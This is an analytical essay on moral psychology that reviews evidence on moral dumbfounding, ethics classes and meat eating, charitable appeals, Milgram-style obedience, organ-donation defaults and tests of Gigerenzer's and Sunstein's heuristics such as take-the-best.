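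*Moral Dumbfounding*, an online guide to this research, describes another finding that Haidt and Bjorklund reported in 2008. Keeping people busy with a mental task increased dumbfounding but didn't change their judgments or their openness to persuasion. This suggests that the search for reasons during the interview did not produce the judgment, but it doesn't rule out reasons that people already had. Someone who has believed since childhood that incest damages families doesn't need to work it out again when she hears about Julie and Mark.

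### Can an argument change what people do?

Someone who condemns an act in an interview may still do it, so evidence about behavior matters more here. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had found that philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but report eating it about as often. He therefore expected a class on the ethics of eating meat to have no detectable effect on what students ate. His co-authors, including the philosopher Peter Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, expected the class to have an effect.

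Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether moral arguments change what students do, using 1,332 students in four large courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article by James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers then tracked what 495 of the students bought, using receipts from campus restaurants. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the first group and stayed at 52 percent in the second. In a questionnaire, 43 percent of the first group and 29 percent of the second agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical.

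But the change may not have come from the argument. The teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were all vegetarians, and some told their students so. Students could also watch a video with footage of factory farms. Depending on the assistant, between 27 and 59 percent of students agreed afterwards that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. If a student stopped buying burgers because her instructor and classmates disapproved of them, imitate-your-peers would explain her behavior as well as a theory of reasons would. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they don't know which part of the teaching worked. They also gave students a voucher for a campus restaurant, and in each group 10 percent of those who used it bought a meal without meat. Only a third of the students used the voucher, so this isn't strong evidence that the class had no effect.

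*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), their follow-up with 730 students, reached the conclusion in its title. This time everyone read Rachels and took part in a discussion, but only half saw a video, which better separates the effect of the video from that of the argument.

The charity readings in the first study had no such success. Students who read Singer's case for giving up luxuries were *less* inclined to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on them. They averaged −0.33 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.04 for students who read about meat. They may have resented the argument, or it may have made them realize how much they would have to give up.

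A similar argument did better in an experiment that compared it with a photograph. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) told American adults that they might win $100 and asked how much of it they would give to a charity for poor children. Some first read a version of Singer's argument that anyone who would save a child drowning in a shallow pond, even at some personal sacrifice, should also pay to save a child far away. They also read that our preference for helping people nearby is a leftover from evolution. Others saw an appeal with a picture of one child in need, and some read nothing.

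| What people saw first | Average pledge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $35.66 |
| Argument | $41.83 |
| Photograph of one child | $45.51 |
| Argument, then photograph | $47.40 |
| Photograph, then argument | $43.94 |

The differences among the four appeals were not statistically significant. People who read the argument gave about $6 more than people who read nothing, but the p-value was 0.036 on a one-tailed test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would double that to about 0.07, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. People who read nothing also had less indication that the researchers hoped they would be generous. Lindauer and colleagues reply that charities always make it clear what they want, which is a fair answer for fundraisers. But a better test of whether people acted on the *content* of the argument would compare it with an equally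 long and earnest text that gave no argument.

One of their measures makes it doubtful that the argument worked by convincing people that they had a duty to help. After pledging, participants rated how much moral responsibility they had to help children in severe poverty. The average was 3.34 for those who had read only the argument and 3.28 for those who had read nothing. People may have raised their pledges for a reason this question doesn't measure, but a sense of moral responsibility is the most obvious one to check.

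Other attempts to increase donations through argument have been less successful. In Nautilus' *This philosophical argument convinced people to give more to charity*, Schwitzgebel recalls that he, May and Chris McVey tried several times to write such an argument and always failed, while moving stories about rescued children succeeded. They eventually held a contest, which Singer and Lindauer won. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* reports three further experiments of this kind and describes the evidence on rational appeals as inconclusive.

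Arguments sometimes seem to change behavior by a few percentage points or a few dollars, while the donor default changed it by about 40 percentage points. This supports Gigerenzer's view that changing the environment is often easier than changing minds, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because giving up meat takes continuing effort and accepting a default takes none.

### Obedience: an order or a reason?

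In Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer, increasing it by 15 volts each time. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the version that later researchers most often repeat, 83 percent of participants continued after he first protested, at 150 volts, and 65 percent went on to 450. Psychiatrists whom Milgram asked beforehand had predicted that 0.1 percent would reach 450 volts.

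In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) repeated this version but stopped everyone at 150 volts to spare them distress. Seventy percent were ready to go on, although he had told them three times that they could leave and keep their $50. In Milgram's study, 79 percent of those who passed 150 volts continued to the end. If the same share of those ready to go on in Burger's study had done so, about 55 percent of all his participants would have reached 450 volts.

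Gigerenzer explains such results by the rule "if a person is an authority, follow requests". He thinks a white coat may be enough to trigger it. In another of Burger's conditions, participants first saw someone else refuse to continue after 90 volts, and 63 percent still went on. Miller points out in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)* that this was not a significant reduction. But Burger had only 70 participants in all, so the drop of seven percentage points amounts to a few people, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Gigerenzer treats this condition as a conflict between two rules, which raises the question of what decides between them.

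Many of Milgram's participants sweated, argued and asked to stop, and then gave the next shock. They apparently saw a reason to quit and didn't act on it, which fits Gigerenzer's account. Milgram's other versions of the experiment are harder to interpret. Full obedience fell to 40 percent when the victim was in the same room, and to about 21 percent when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone. Moving the victim closer made his pain harder to ignore, but it didn't make the pain a better reason to stop. The experimenter had the same authority on the telephone as in the room, so a simple rule of obeying authority doesn't predict the second drop.

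There is some evidence that beliefs about the pain mattered. Using records from Milgram's archive, Gina Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were hurting the man gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. We would expect this under Davidson's test if the man's pain was a reason for stopping. But the participants described their beliefs afterwards, and those who had given severe shocks would have been glad to say they never thought the shocks were real.

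The most direct challenge to the authority rule comes from how people who hesitated responded to the experimenter's prompts. He had four, to be used in sequence: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice, you must go on". Only the last is unmistakably an order. In 2011 Burger, Zackary Girgis and Caroline Manning reanalyzed the sessions from the replication and found that the more a prompt sounded like an order, the less well it worked. Nobody who heard the fourth one continued. If people were simply following an authority's requests, the clearest order should not have been the least effective.

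However, only people who had already resisted three times heard the fourth prompt, so they may have been the most determined to stop. Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem in 2014 by giving each participant only one kind of prompt. They used a milder task, in which people chose negative words to describe increasingly pleasant groups. People persisted longest when the prompt appealed to the needs of the experiment, and gave up soonest when it was a direct order. Haslam and Reicher concluded that Milgram's participants had continued because they identified with the scientist and thought his research was worthwhile, which they call "engaged followership". On this view, people who gave the shocks were acting on a reason, though a bad one.

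Gigerenzer could adjust his rule to say that people follow an authority only while he seems legitimate. A scientist has some standing to say what his experiment requires, but not to tell a volunteer that he has no choice. In Burger's study, participants had also been told three times that they could withdraw, which contradicted the prompt that they had no choice. The adjusted rule fits the results, but it now depends on whether people accept the authority's right to be obeyed, which is close to whether they see a reason to obey him.

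People may also respond to "the experiment requires it" as a cue, hardly considering whether it is true. Ellen Langer and colleagues found something like this in 1978, when they had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed when she gave no reason, 94 percent when she said she was in a rush, and 93 percent when she said only that she had to make copies. With twenty pages, 24 percent agreed when she gave no reason or said only that she had to make copies, and 42 percent when she said she was in a rush. So people seem to check the quality of a reason more carefully when agreeing would inconvenience them more. Choosing unkind words in a psychology study is very little inconvenience. Haslam, Reicher and Birney's experiment would be more informative if some participants learned halfway through that a mistake had made the data useless. Participants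 who were acting for the sake of science should then stop, while those who were only responding to a scientist's request should carry on.

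## Do the named heuristics explain the behavior or rename it?

Gigerenzer explains obedience in Milgram's experiments by the rule "if a person is an authority, follow requests". Unless he adds something to the rule, this comes close to saying that people obeyed because they were obeying. He made the same complaint about Kahneman and Tversky in 1996. They had written that people make fewer mistakes when a question uses frequencies because the question makes the correct answer "transparent" by providing "a salient cue". Gigerenzer replied that this did not help explain which cues are salient, or why, and called it redescription, which means restating the behavior in other words and presenting that as an explanation.

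In his view, a psychologist who proposes a heuristic should say what triggers it, what steps a person follows, and what result would show that people aren't using it. Some of his own four rules meet this standard much better than others.

| Rule | Trigger | What the person does | What would count against it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Repeated dealings with one person | Is kind at first, then copies the other's last act | Being nasty to someone who has just been kind | What counts as kind or nasty outside a game |
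| Equality heuristic | A resource to share | Divides it equally | Unequal shares | Equal shares of what, and among whom |
| Imitate-your-peers | Peers whose behavior is visible | Does what most of them do | Siding with the minority | Who the peers are |
| Default heuristic | An option marked as the default | Nothing | Switching | Why people do nothing |

### Tit-for-tat and equal division

Someone who follows tit-for-tat remembers only the other person's last act. After the first meeting, therefore,

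P(kind now | everything the other has done) = P(kind now | the other's last act)

This is a strong claim, and it is probably false in Gigerenzer's own example of a marriage. Suppose a man has been nasty to his wife for ten years and brings her flowers one morning. If she follows tit-for-tat, she should be as kind to him that day as a woman whose husband has always been kind. By the 1996 standard, it is a strength of the rule that we can easily see how it might be wrong.

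Tit-for-tat is less precise if a researcher may swap it for tit-for-two-tats after seeing what people do, because either response to a single nasty act then fits one of the two rules. But under either rule, no one should be nasty right after a kind act or kind right after two nasty ones, so people's behavior can still contradict both. A researcher who studies real couples also has to decide what counts as nasty. It would help to have strangers rate recordings of the husband before anyone looks at the wife's response.

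The steps of the equality heuristic are just as clear, and Gigerenzer says more about what triggers it than he does for most of his rules. He borrows the anthropologist Alan Fiske's distinction between "equality matching" relationships, where people keep track of favors and know what would restore the balance, and "market pricing" relationships, where they weigh costs and benefits. Suppose two people earn $80 for painting a fence, and one worked three hours while the other worked one. Gigerenzer would expect them to take $40 each if they have an equality matching relationship, like parents who take turns babysitting. People in a market pricing relationship, such as business partners, would be more likely to split the money $60 to $20. This is a prediction if the researcher identifies the relationship beforehand. If she infers it from how the painters divided the money, she is only redescribing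 what they did.

She also has to know what N is. A donor with $120 to give to one local charity and three overseas ones could divide it equally among the four charities, giving each $30, or equally between local and overseas causes, giving the local charity $60 and each overseas charity $20.

The equality heuristic also has consequences its name doesn't suggest, such as middle children getting less parental time than their siblings. In 2008 the economist Joseph Price found a related pattern in American time diaries. Parents gave their children roughly equal time on any given day but spent less time with them as they grew older, so first-borns got 20 to 30 minutes more a day than second-borns did at the same age. Parents who divide each day equally would produce this inequality without intending it. But parents who read to both children at once, or take both to the park, also give them equal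 time without necessarily following any rule about sharing.

### Who counts as a peer

Imitate-your-peers looks just as simple until a researcher tries to use it. A 16-year-old may belong to a church group where most people have pledged to abstain from sex, a class where few have, and a soccer team that is divided. Whatever she does, she will probably be acting like most of the people in at least one group. If each of k groups is equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them matches her behavior is

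1 − (1/2)ᵏ

With three groups, this is 88 percent. Real groups overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a researcher who picks the peers after seeing the behavior will still rarely be wrong.

The remedy is to ask students to name their friends in advance. The rule then predicts that a student with ten friends will be much more likely to drink if six of them drink than if four do, but no more likely if four do than if one does. If she becomes steadily more likely to drink with each additional friend who does, her friends may be influencing her, but she isn't following the majority. People also choose friends who resemble them, so it would be better to study peers they didn't choose, such as randomly assigned college roommates.

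Gigerenzer also has more than one rule for the same situation. When most participants in Burger's study continued after seeing someone else refuse, he could say that they followed the authority. If most had stopped, he could have said that they imitated their peer. He had objected to Kahneman and Tversky's account of base rates for allowing the same freedom to explain either result.

### Organ donors who do nothing

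Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, point out that every organ donation policy must have a default for people who take no action. In the European countries they compared, the share of people who were potential donors ranged from about 4 percent in Denmark to 27.5 percent in the Netherlands where people have to opt in. Where people have to opt out, it was 86 percent in Sweden and at least 98 percent in the other countries.

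These figures show how powerful the law is, but they are weak evidence about how people decide. An Austrian who has never heard of the donor register is a potential donor, and so is one who thought about it for a week and decided not to object. The first made no decision, so there is no decision process to explain. Actual donation rates also differ much less between countries than the shares of potential donors do. Gigerenzer cites an estimate by Abadie and Gay that, after allowing for other factors such as fatal road accidents, donation rates are 25 to 30 percent higher on average in countries with presumed consent. The review *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health care needed to obtain organs.

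In the online experiment that Johnson and Goldstein ran, where everyone had to decide, the exact figures were 42 percent with an opt-in default, 82 percent with an opt-out default and 79 percent with no default. Suppose that a share h of people always keep the default, and that the rest follow their own preference, with a share p of them wanting to donate. Then

opt-in: (1 − h)p = 0.42

opt-out: h + (1 − h)p = 0.82

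Subtracting the first equation from the second gives h = 0.40, so p = 0.70. The model therefore predicts that 70 percent would agree without a default, and the actual figure was 79 percent. The experiment had only 161 participants in three groups, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with four in ten people following the default heuristic.

Applied to whole countries, the same calculation implies that many more Danes than Swedes follow the rule. Gigerenzer reports a survey in which 69 percent of Danes and 81 percent of Swedes said they were willing to donate. Only 4 percent of Danes were registered, so about 94 percent would have to be following the rule. In Sweden 14 percent had opted out and at most 19 percent were unwilling, so most of the unwilling seem to have acted on their preference. No more than about a quarter of Swedes need to have been following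 the rule. These figures are rough because the survey and the registers come from different years. Gigerenzer says that most citizens in all 12 countries he compares appear to rely on the same heuristic, but the Swedish figures are consistent with most Swedes not relying on it. If having a default is enough to trigger the rule, it is hard to see why so many more Danes than Swedes would follow it.

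### Why people might keep the default

Someone might keep a default to save effort. Besides the paperwork, Johnson and Goldstein mention the mental effort and emotional strain of changing one's donor status, since deciding about organ donation means thinking about one's own death.

She might also take the default as advice. Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein tested this in 2006 with four experiments on organ donation and retirement savings. They found that policymakers' attitudes can show in the defaults they choose, and that people see the default as the recommended option.

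Or the default might serve as a reference point, so that switching feels like giving something up. Keller (2011) lists loss aversion, weighing losses more heavily than gains, among the "overlapping reasons" that opt-out policies work. Isaac Dinner, Eric Johnson, Daniel Goldstein and Kaiya Liu studied this explanation in 2011 by asking people to choose between two kinds of light bulb. They found that the default affected what people thought about while deciding, and that changing the order of those thoughts could weaken the default's effect. This fits the suggestion in *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) that people construct their answer about donation when asked, so the form of the question influences it.

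A single comparison of two defaults cannot separate these processes. Let b be how much better a person thinks the other option is, judged without regard to the default. She switches only if

b > e + a + r

where e is the effort of switching, a is the weight she gives to the implied advice, and r is the extra weight she gives to what she would lose. If she keeps the default, a researcher learns that the sum on the right is at least as large as b, but not which part of it is responsible. "She followed the default heuristic" is then a name for the whole sum.

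Researchers can separate the parts by changing the conditions. The table shows what should happen to the default effect.

| Why people keep the default | They distrust whoever set it | Switching costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| To save effort | No change | Disappears |
| They take it as advice | Disappears or reverses | No change |
| It is their reference point | No change | No change |
| They always keep defaults | No change | No change |

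Participants in the online experiment had to answer either way, so paperwork can't explain the 40-percentage-point difference. The effort of thinking might explain some of it, because people could accept the default without considering the question.

In two shopping experiments published in 2004, Christina Brown and Aradhna Krishna found that the size and even the direction of the default effect depended on how people interpreted the seller's choice of default. Defaults could backfire when people were suspicious. People who keep every default would not behave this way.

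Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, in a 2019 meta-analysis. On average, defaults had a substantial effect of 0.68 standard deviations, but some studies found no significant effect, and two found that making an option the default made people less likely to choose it. Defaults worked better when people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as what they already had. This supports both the advice and the reference-point explanations, but the studies also differed in other ways, so the evidence is weaker than that from an experiment that varies one factor at a time.

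It is less clear how good the advice is. *The Power of Doing Nothing*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes a game in which one player tried to steer another toward one of two options and could set either one as the default. Margaret Neale and her colleagues were surprised that these players often didn't use the default to get their way. If people who want an option are no more likely to make it the default than people who don't, the default is not evidence of what they want. Someone may still take it as advice, but she would then be making a mistake.

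Gigerenzer's explanation is that keeping defaults, like imitating peers, helps coordinate a group. This may explain how the habit arose, but he could also test whether it explains what people do now. Suppose a state assigned each resident a default at random and told everyone it had done so. Keeping one's default would no longer make people behave alike, so if people still kept theirs, coordination couldn't be their reason.

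Each way of reading the default heuristic therefore has a problem. If it means that people keep any default, it is precise, but the experiments with suspicious shoppers are evidence against it. Gigerenzer could restrict it to defaults that people trust, but then most of the explanation comes from the theory that people take defaults as advice. If he doesn't specify why people keep defaults, the heuristic only names the effect that the other theories are meant to explain. Why people keep defaults also matters for policy. If effort is the main obstacle, a government could get more donors by simplifying the form, but a government that people distrust might lose donors by presuming their consent.

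### How new heuristics multiply

The same difficulty is greater for Sunstein's heuristics because he proposes so many. Rachlinski (2008) wrote in *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy* that Sunstein "seems, at times, to be inventing new heuristics", citing the "cold-heart heuristic", "do not play God" and the Justice Scalia heuristic. Sunstein acknowledged that critics might reasonably say some of his heuristics apply ad hoc rather than predictably.

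The discussion of Sunstein's 2005 article shows how easily the list of heuristics can grow. The psychologist Richard Gerrig described a film in which a con man tries to cheat an elderly woman over the telephone, and viewers find themselves hoping he will succeed. This looks like an exception to "punish, and do not reward, betrayals of trust", but Gerrig suggested that another heuristic, "the hero should succeed", takes precedence. Another commentator, Harold Herzog, noted that American law protects dogs but not rats, perhaps because of a heuristic that pests are bad. In his reply, Sunstein proposed one more, "protect nonhuman animals to the extent that they resemble human beings". Each suggestion is plausible, but if a theory adds a rule for every surprising case, no such case can count as evidence against it.

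Sunstein's answer to Paul Weirich makes this problem worse. Weirich thought that people oppose tradable pollution permits because they see pollution as uncooperative and want to ban it, much as they would rather ban parking in front of a hospital than charge a high fee for it. Sunstein replied that even if this were right, Weirich had argued for it by offering an alternative set of heuristics. But Weirich meant his account as a rival explanation, in which people balance several reasons. If rival explanations count as further heuristics, it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that people aren't using heuristics.

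Rachlinski regards Sunstein's more specific heuristics as mostly an advance. Earlier research assumed that everyone uses the same few mental shortcuts for all judgments of a certain type. But people with different political outlooks fear different things, and not everyone gets the Linda problem wrong. A rule about betrayal allows for these differences, because people can disagree about what counts as betrayal.

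The problem with this flexibility is that the explanation can fit any reaction, as one of Rachlinski's own examples shows. He says gun owners might not feel betrayed by a gun accident, or might feel more betrayed because they bought the gun for protection. Opponents of guns might see the accident as an ironic betrayal, or might think the owner got what was to be expected. Rachlinski acknowledges that the research doesn't fully identify how or why people come to see something as a breach of trust.

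But specific rules don't have to be vague. Koehler and Gershoff found that people would punish a robbery more severely if a security guard committed it than if a stranger did. People were also more outraged by a factory fire when the faulty wiring was in a smoke alarm than when it was in a refrigerator. The harm was the same in each pair, and most of us can say in advance which case involves a betrayal. For disputed cases such as gun accidents, researchers could measure betrayal separately, as Kahneman and Tversky did with resemblance.

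The cold-heart heuristic also produced a testable prediction. Sunstein imagined one company that knows its product will kill ten of its ten million customers, and another that knows its product gives each of ten million customers a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases, but he predicted that people would punish the first company more. He had no data yet, so he could have been proved wrong. "Do not tamper with nature" is harder to test, because people accept plenty of tampering, and they came to accept in vitro fertilization once they got used to it. Sunstein says that societies differ in what they count as playing God, but he doesn't say how to tell in advance what a society will object to.

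### How long a loose label is useful

Sunstein hoped mainly to encourage further research, and Gigerenzer offered his four rules as a starting point. A loose label can be useful at this early stage. Researchers had to notice that defaults matter in organ donation, insurance and retirement savings before they could ask whether the same process was at work in all of them. Even in his attack on Kahneman and Tversky, Gigerenzer called their loose descriptions of heuristics in the early 1970s understandable. He also allowed that researchers can begin by measuring something like representativeness, as long as they eventually say more exactly what they are measuring.

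He thought 25 years was too long to wait. By that measure, Sunstein would have until 2030 to sharpen the heuristics he listed in 2005, and Gigerenzer until 2035. But a fixed number of years is a poor test, since some questions get far more attention than others. It makes more sense to stop relying on a label once researchers have identified different processes it could refer to and found ways to tell them apart. They had done this for defaults by 2006, four years before Gigerenzer put the default heuristic on his list. Anyone who uses the term now should say whether they mean effort, advice, a reference point or something else.

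Imitate-your-peers can still be useful as a loose label, because people may copy others for several reasons and researchers may not know which one matters in a given case. But researchers need to say who the peers are before they look at the behavior, or they can't even establish that people are copying anyone.

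## What tests of the underlying process have found

Researchers have tested take-the-best much more thoroughly than any of Gigerenzer's four social rules, because its steps leave little room for interpretation. In most of these tests, people judge non-moral questions, such as which company's shares will do better or which of two cities is larger. But the tests are the best available evidence on whether people decide by rules of this kind at all.

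### Why choices alone may not tell

If the volunteer gives injury 4 points, being alone 2 and asking for help 1, she always makes the same choice as someone using take-the-best, because the points she adds later can't outweigh the first difference she finds. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, found weights like these in 4 of the 20 real data sets they had used to compare take-the-best with regression. In those four data sets, someone who used the linear model's weights would make the same choices as someone who used take-the-best, so researchers couldn't tell which method a person was using from any number of choices.

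Recording which facts a person looks up doesn't always show whether she is adding up points or using take-the-best. If her three cues are worth 4, 2 and 1 points, she could add them and stop as soon as the remaining points can't change the result. That happens at the first difference, which is also where take-the-best stops. To separate the two strategies, a researcher needs someone whose weights are more like 4, 3 and 2. If she is adding, she should keep looking after finding that only one person is injured, because the other two cues together could outweigh the injury.

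### Watching people buy information

Researchers can see which facts people look up by hiding the facts and charging for them. Bröder (2000), in *Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic*, had participants act as stockbrokers choosing between the shares of two fictional companies. Participants could first buy up to four facts, such as whether each company was well established. About 65 percent made choices that fit take-the-best when the facts were expensive, compared with about 15 percent when they were cheaper or free.

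Even the higher figure came from a design that favored the heuristic. Bröder told participants how valid each cue was and let them buy cues only in order of validity. Newell and Shanks, in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (2003), let people buy in any order. Their first experiment had 16 participants, who had to work out the validities (0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69) during 60 practice trials. Most didn't learn them well. If everyone had always bought the cues in order of validity, the cues' average positions in the buying order would have been 1, 2, 3 and 4, but they were 2.21, 2.23, 2.82 and 2.66. In two later experiments people came much closer to the right order, and take-the-best was more common when they knew the validities.

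People had the most trouble with the stopping rule. Many kept buying cues after finding one that separated the two companies, though the extra cues weren't worth their price. Each cue cost 1p, and in one group a correct answer earned 10p. If the best cue favored one company, buying the other three would raise the chance of a correct answer by about 3 percentage points (assuming, as the experiment did, that the cues err independently). That gain is worth about 0.3p, but the three cues cost 3p.

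The extra purchases are evidence against take-the-best, but they aren't evidence that people were carefully weighing costs and benefits. Stopping at the first cue that separated the companies fits take-the-best, but it doesn't show that a person used it, because someone who calculated the value of further information perfectly would also have stopped there.

Newell, Nicola Weston and Shanks counted how many people followed take-the-best's search, stopping and decision rules. In two experiments, most participants used some frugal strategy, but only a third consistently followed all three rules. In the second experiment, 38 percent kept buying an objectively useless cue.

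Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, reviewed the work of both their laboratories and reported that people often depart from the search rule too. Take-the-best orders cues by validity alone, but a highly valid cue is of little use if it hardly ever separates the options. With some practice, people tended to search by a measure called success, which also counts how often a cue separates them. If v is a cue's validity and d the share of pairs it separates, then someone who uses only that cue, and guesses otherwise, will be right at a rate of

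success = vd + 0.5(1 − d)

A cue with a validity of 0.90 that separates one pair in ten has a success of 0.54. A cue with a validity of 0.70 that separates half the pairs has a success of 0.60, so people who search by success look at it first. Defenders of take-the-best could accept this as a small revision, since a person can search by success and still base the decision on one reason.

The evidence on the recognition heuristic is harder for defenders of fast-and-frugal heuristics to explain. Under this rule, someone who recognizes only one of two cities infers that it is the larger one, whatever else she knows about it. In an experiment whose conditions should have been ideal for the rule, other knowledge still affected the decisions of half the participants.

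Bröder and Newell think that stopping at the first useful cue, as take-the-best does, may be the exception. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, claim that competitive tests have provided evidence for "people's adaptive use of heuristics". Both claims have some support. Bröder and his colleagues kept the price of information constant but varied how well take-the-best paid compared with weighing everything. Across 11 conditions, people's choices fit take-the-best more often when it paid better, with a correlation of 0.83. This also answers the suspicion that people in the earlier experiments were just reluctant to spend money. But in every condition many people used the less profitable strategy, and newcomers to the task tended to start by looking at too much rather than too little. This counts against the view that simple rules are people's normal way of deciding, at least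 when information is easy to get.

### Several rules or one adjustable process

Everyone in the stockbroker experiments might have been using the same process with different amounts of caution. In an evidence accumulation model, a person gathers evidence until the case for one option reaches a threshold, and then chooses that option. Someone with a low threshold stops after one good cue and appears to be using take-the-best, while someone with a high threshold looks at nearly everything and appears to be weighing and adding. In this model, a person lowers her threshold when information gets more expensive, rather than switching to a different rule.

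Bröder and Newell acknowledge that existing data did not clearly favor either account. Newell, Collins and Lee had found in 2007 that the threshold model did better than the simpler models on a measure that penalizes flexibility. The penalty matters because an adjustable threshold can fit many kinds of behavior, so a good fit alone would have been weak evidence for the model. If the threshold account is right, the "toolbox" is a convenient way to describe the extremes of one process, and researchers should ask what sets the threshold.

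Gigerenzer's case also depends partly on the idea that weighing many facts is hard. In *Fast and effective*, 26 participants each chose the better of two job candidates 600 times, given three to five ratings of each and the importance of every rating. They took about 1.5 seconds per choice and were right about 86 percent of the time. The researchers classified 59 percent of the participants as weighing and adding, and only 29 percent as using take-the-best. The result shows that someone who answers in two seconds may have weighed several things. It is weak evidence about cases where people must search for facts, because the participants had all the ratings in front of them.

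Using less information does not always make people faster. *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both* compared take-the-best with tallying, which counts the cues on each side. When the cues appeared in random order and colors marked their values, tallying was faster, because people could take in the colors at a glance but had to search for the best cue. When the researchers put the cues in order of validity and removed the colors, take-the-best was faster. Researchers therefore can't infer which rule someone used from their speed unless they know how hard each step of the rule is with the display used.

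Gigerenzer and his colleagues have defended their program by comparing it with vaguer alternatives. The psychologists Jonathan Evans and David Over argued that it needed a dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive type and a slow, reflective one. Marewski, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, in *We favor formal models of heuristics rather than lists of loose dichotomies* (2010), replied that such a theory is too vague to be useful, whereas theirs predicts how many mistakes a rule will make. Suppose someone recognizes half of a set of cities, and the recognized city is the larger one in 80 percent of the pairs where she recognizes only one. She recognizes exactly one city in about half of all pairs and has to guess in the rest, so she will be right in

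0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65

or 65 percent of all pairs.

They also gave figures for the managers' rule of writing off any customer who has bought nothing for nine months (six at one company). At three companies, the rule classified 83, 77 and 77 percent of customers correctly, compared with 75, 77 and 74 percent for a standard statistical model.

This is a good answer to the complaint that heuristics are only labels, but a poor one to the complaint that people don't use them, which is the gap in the evidence that Kahneman pointed to. The 65 percent is what a person would score by following the rule, and it doesn't show that people follow it. However, Newell and his colleagues could test take-the-best only because it was specified so exactly, and dual-process theories seldom allow findings like theirs that only a third of people follow every step.

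### Tests with moral decisions

Gigerenzer says of a project led by Julian Marewski, "We assume that moral decision-making processes also follow this pattern" (*True or False*, Max Planck Institute for Human Development). Anna Coenen and Marewski then tested this assumption in *Predicting moral judgments of corporate responsibility with formal decision heuristics* (2009). Participants judged which of two companies had behaved more fairly in dealing with the consequences of the financial crisis. The study compared three models: one that weighs and adds the facts, one that adds them with equal weights, and a rule that, like take-the-best, decides by the first important difference.

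All three models predicted most participants' decisions better than chance. This shows that researchers can apply the models to moral judgments, which was one of the study's aims, but it is weak evidence that people use any particular one. The models agree whenever all the differences favor the same company, so in those cases the choices of a person who uses one model will also fit the other two. Researchers can tell them apart only in cases where the models disagree, such as when one company did best on the most important point and worse on all the others.

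Bail decisions are a tougher test, since a magistrate's choice can send someone to jail. In 2003 Mandeep Dhami found that the matching heuristic, a one-reason rule, predicted these decisions better than a model that weighed the facts. Gigerenzer's claim about British magistrates rests on this study. Other researchers could not reproduce the result in 2008, when they compared the two kinds of model on 639 archived case files, with the number and order of variables selected separately for each model. The heuristic still did nearly as well as weighing while using only a fraction of the information, which makes it useful for forecasting court decisions. But court files contain only the facts and the decision, and neither study could show what anyone had looked at or in what order.

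Tyszka and Zaleskiewicz, in *The strength of emotions in moral judgment and decision-making under risk*, used another of Gigerenzer's models, the priority heuristic. Under this heuristic, someone choosing between two gambles first compares their worst outcomes. If these are too similar, she compares how likely the worst outcomes are, and only then looks at the best ones. They found that people attended to outcomes and probabilities if breaking a moral norm didn't arouse strong negative emotions. This suggests a condition under which the heuristic might apply to moral choices, but it doesn't establish that people followed its steps. Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen had already tested those steps with ordinary gambles in 2008 by recording what people looked at. Their participants looked back and forth within a single gamble more than the heuristic allows.

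Nadine Fleischhut and Gigerenzer asked in a 2013 chapter whether simple heuristics can explain moral inconsistencies, such as a person helping on one occasion and not on another. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with plenty of time, 63 percent stopped to help, compared with 10 percent of those who were late. A late student could have followed a rule to keep walking if he was late, without considering anything else, or he could have weighed his appointment against the man's need. Darley and Batson weren't comparing models of decision making, and their result fits both explanations. To distinguish between them, one could vary how ill the man looks, which should affect late students' decisions only if they weigh his need.

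In 2015, Philip Pärnamets and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they considered moral questions, such as whether murder is ever justified. A computer picked one of the possible answers at random and prompted people to decide once they had looked at it long enough. They then chose that answer somewhat more often than chance. An accumulation model would predict this, because the prompt came when the evidence briefly favored that answer. But when Newell and Mike Le Pelley tried the method in 2018, it worked for perceptual judgments and not for complex moral ones.

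Of Gigerenzer's four social rules, tit-for-tat has been tested most directly against specific rivals, by economists studying the prisoner's dilemma. They face the same problem of mimicry, because against a partner who always cooperates, tit-for-tat produces the same moves as unconditional cooperation or "grim trigger", which cooperates until the partner first defects and then always defects. To tell such strategies apart, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had participants in a 2019 study write down a strategy that would play in their place. Writing it down hardly changed how people behaved. Tit-for-tat was among the common choices, along with grim trigger and constant defection. The strategies people chose for cooperating also changed with the payoffs.

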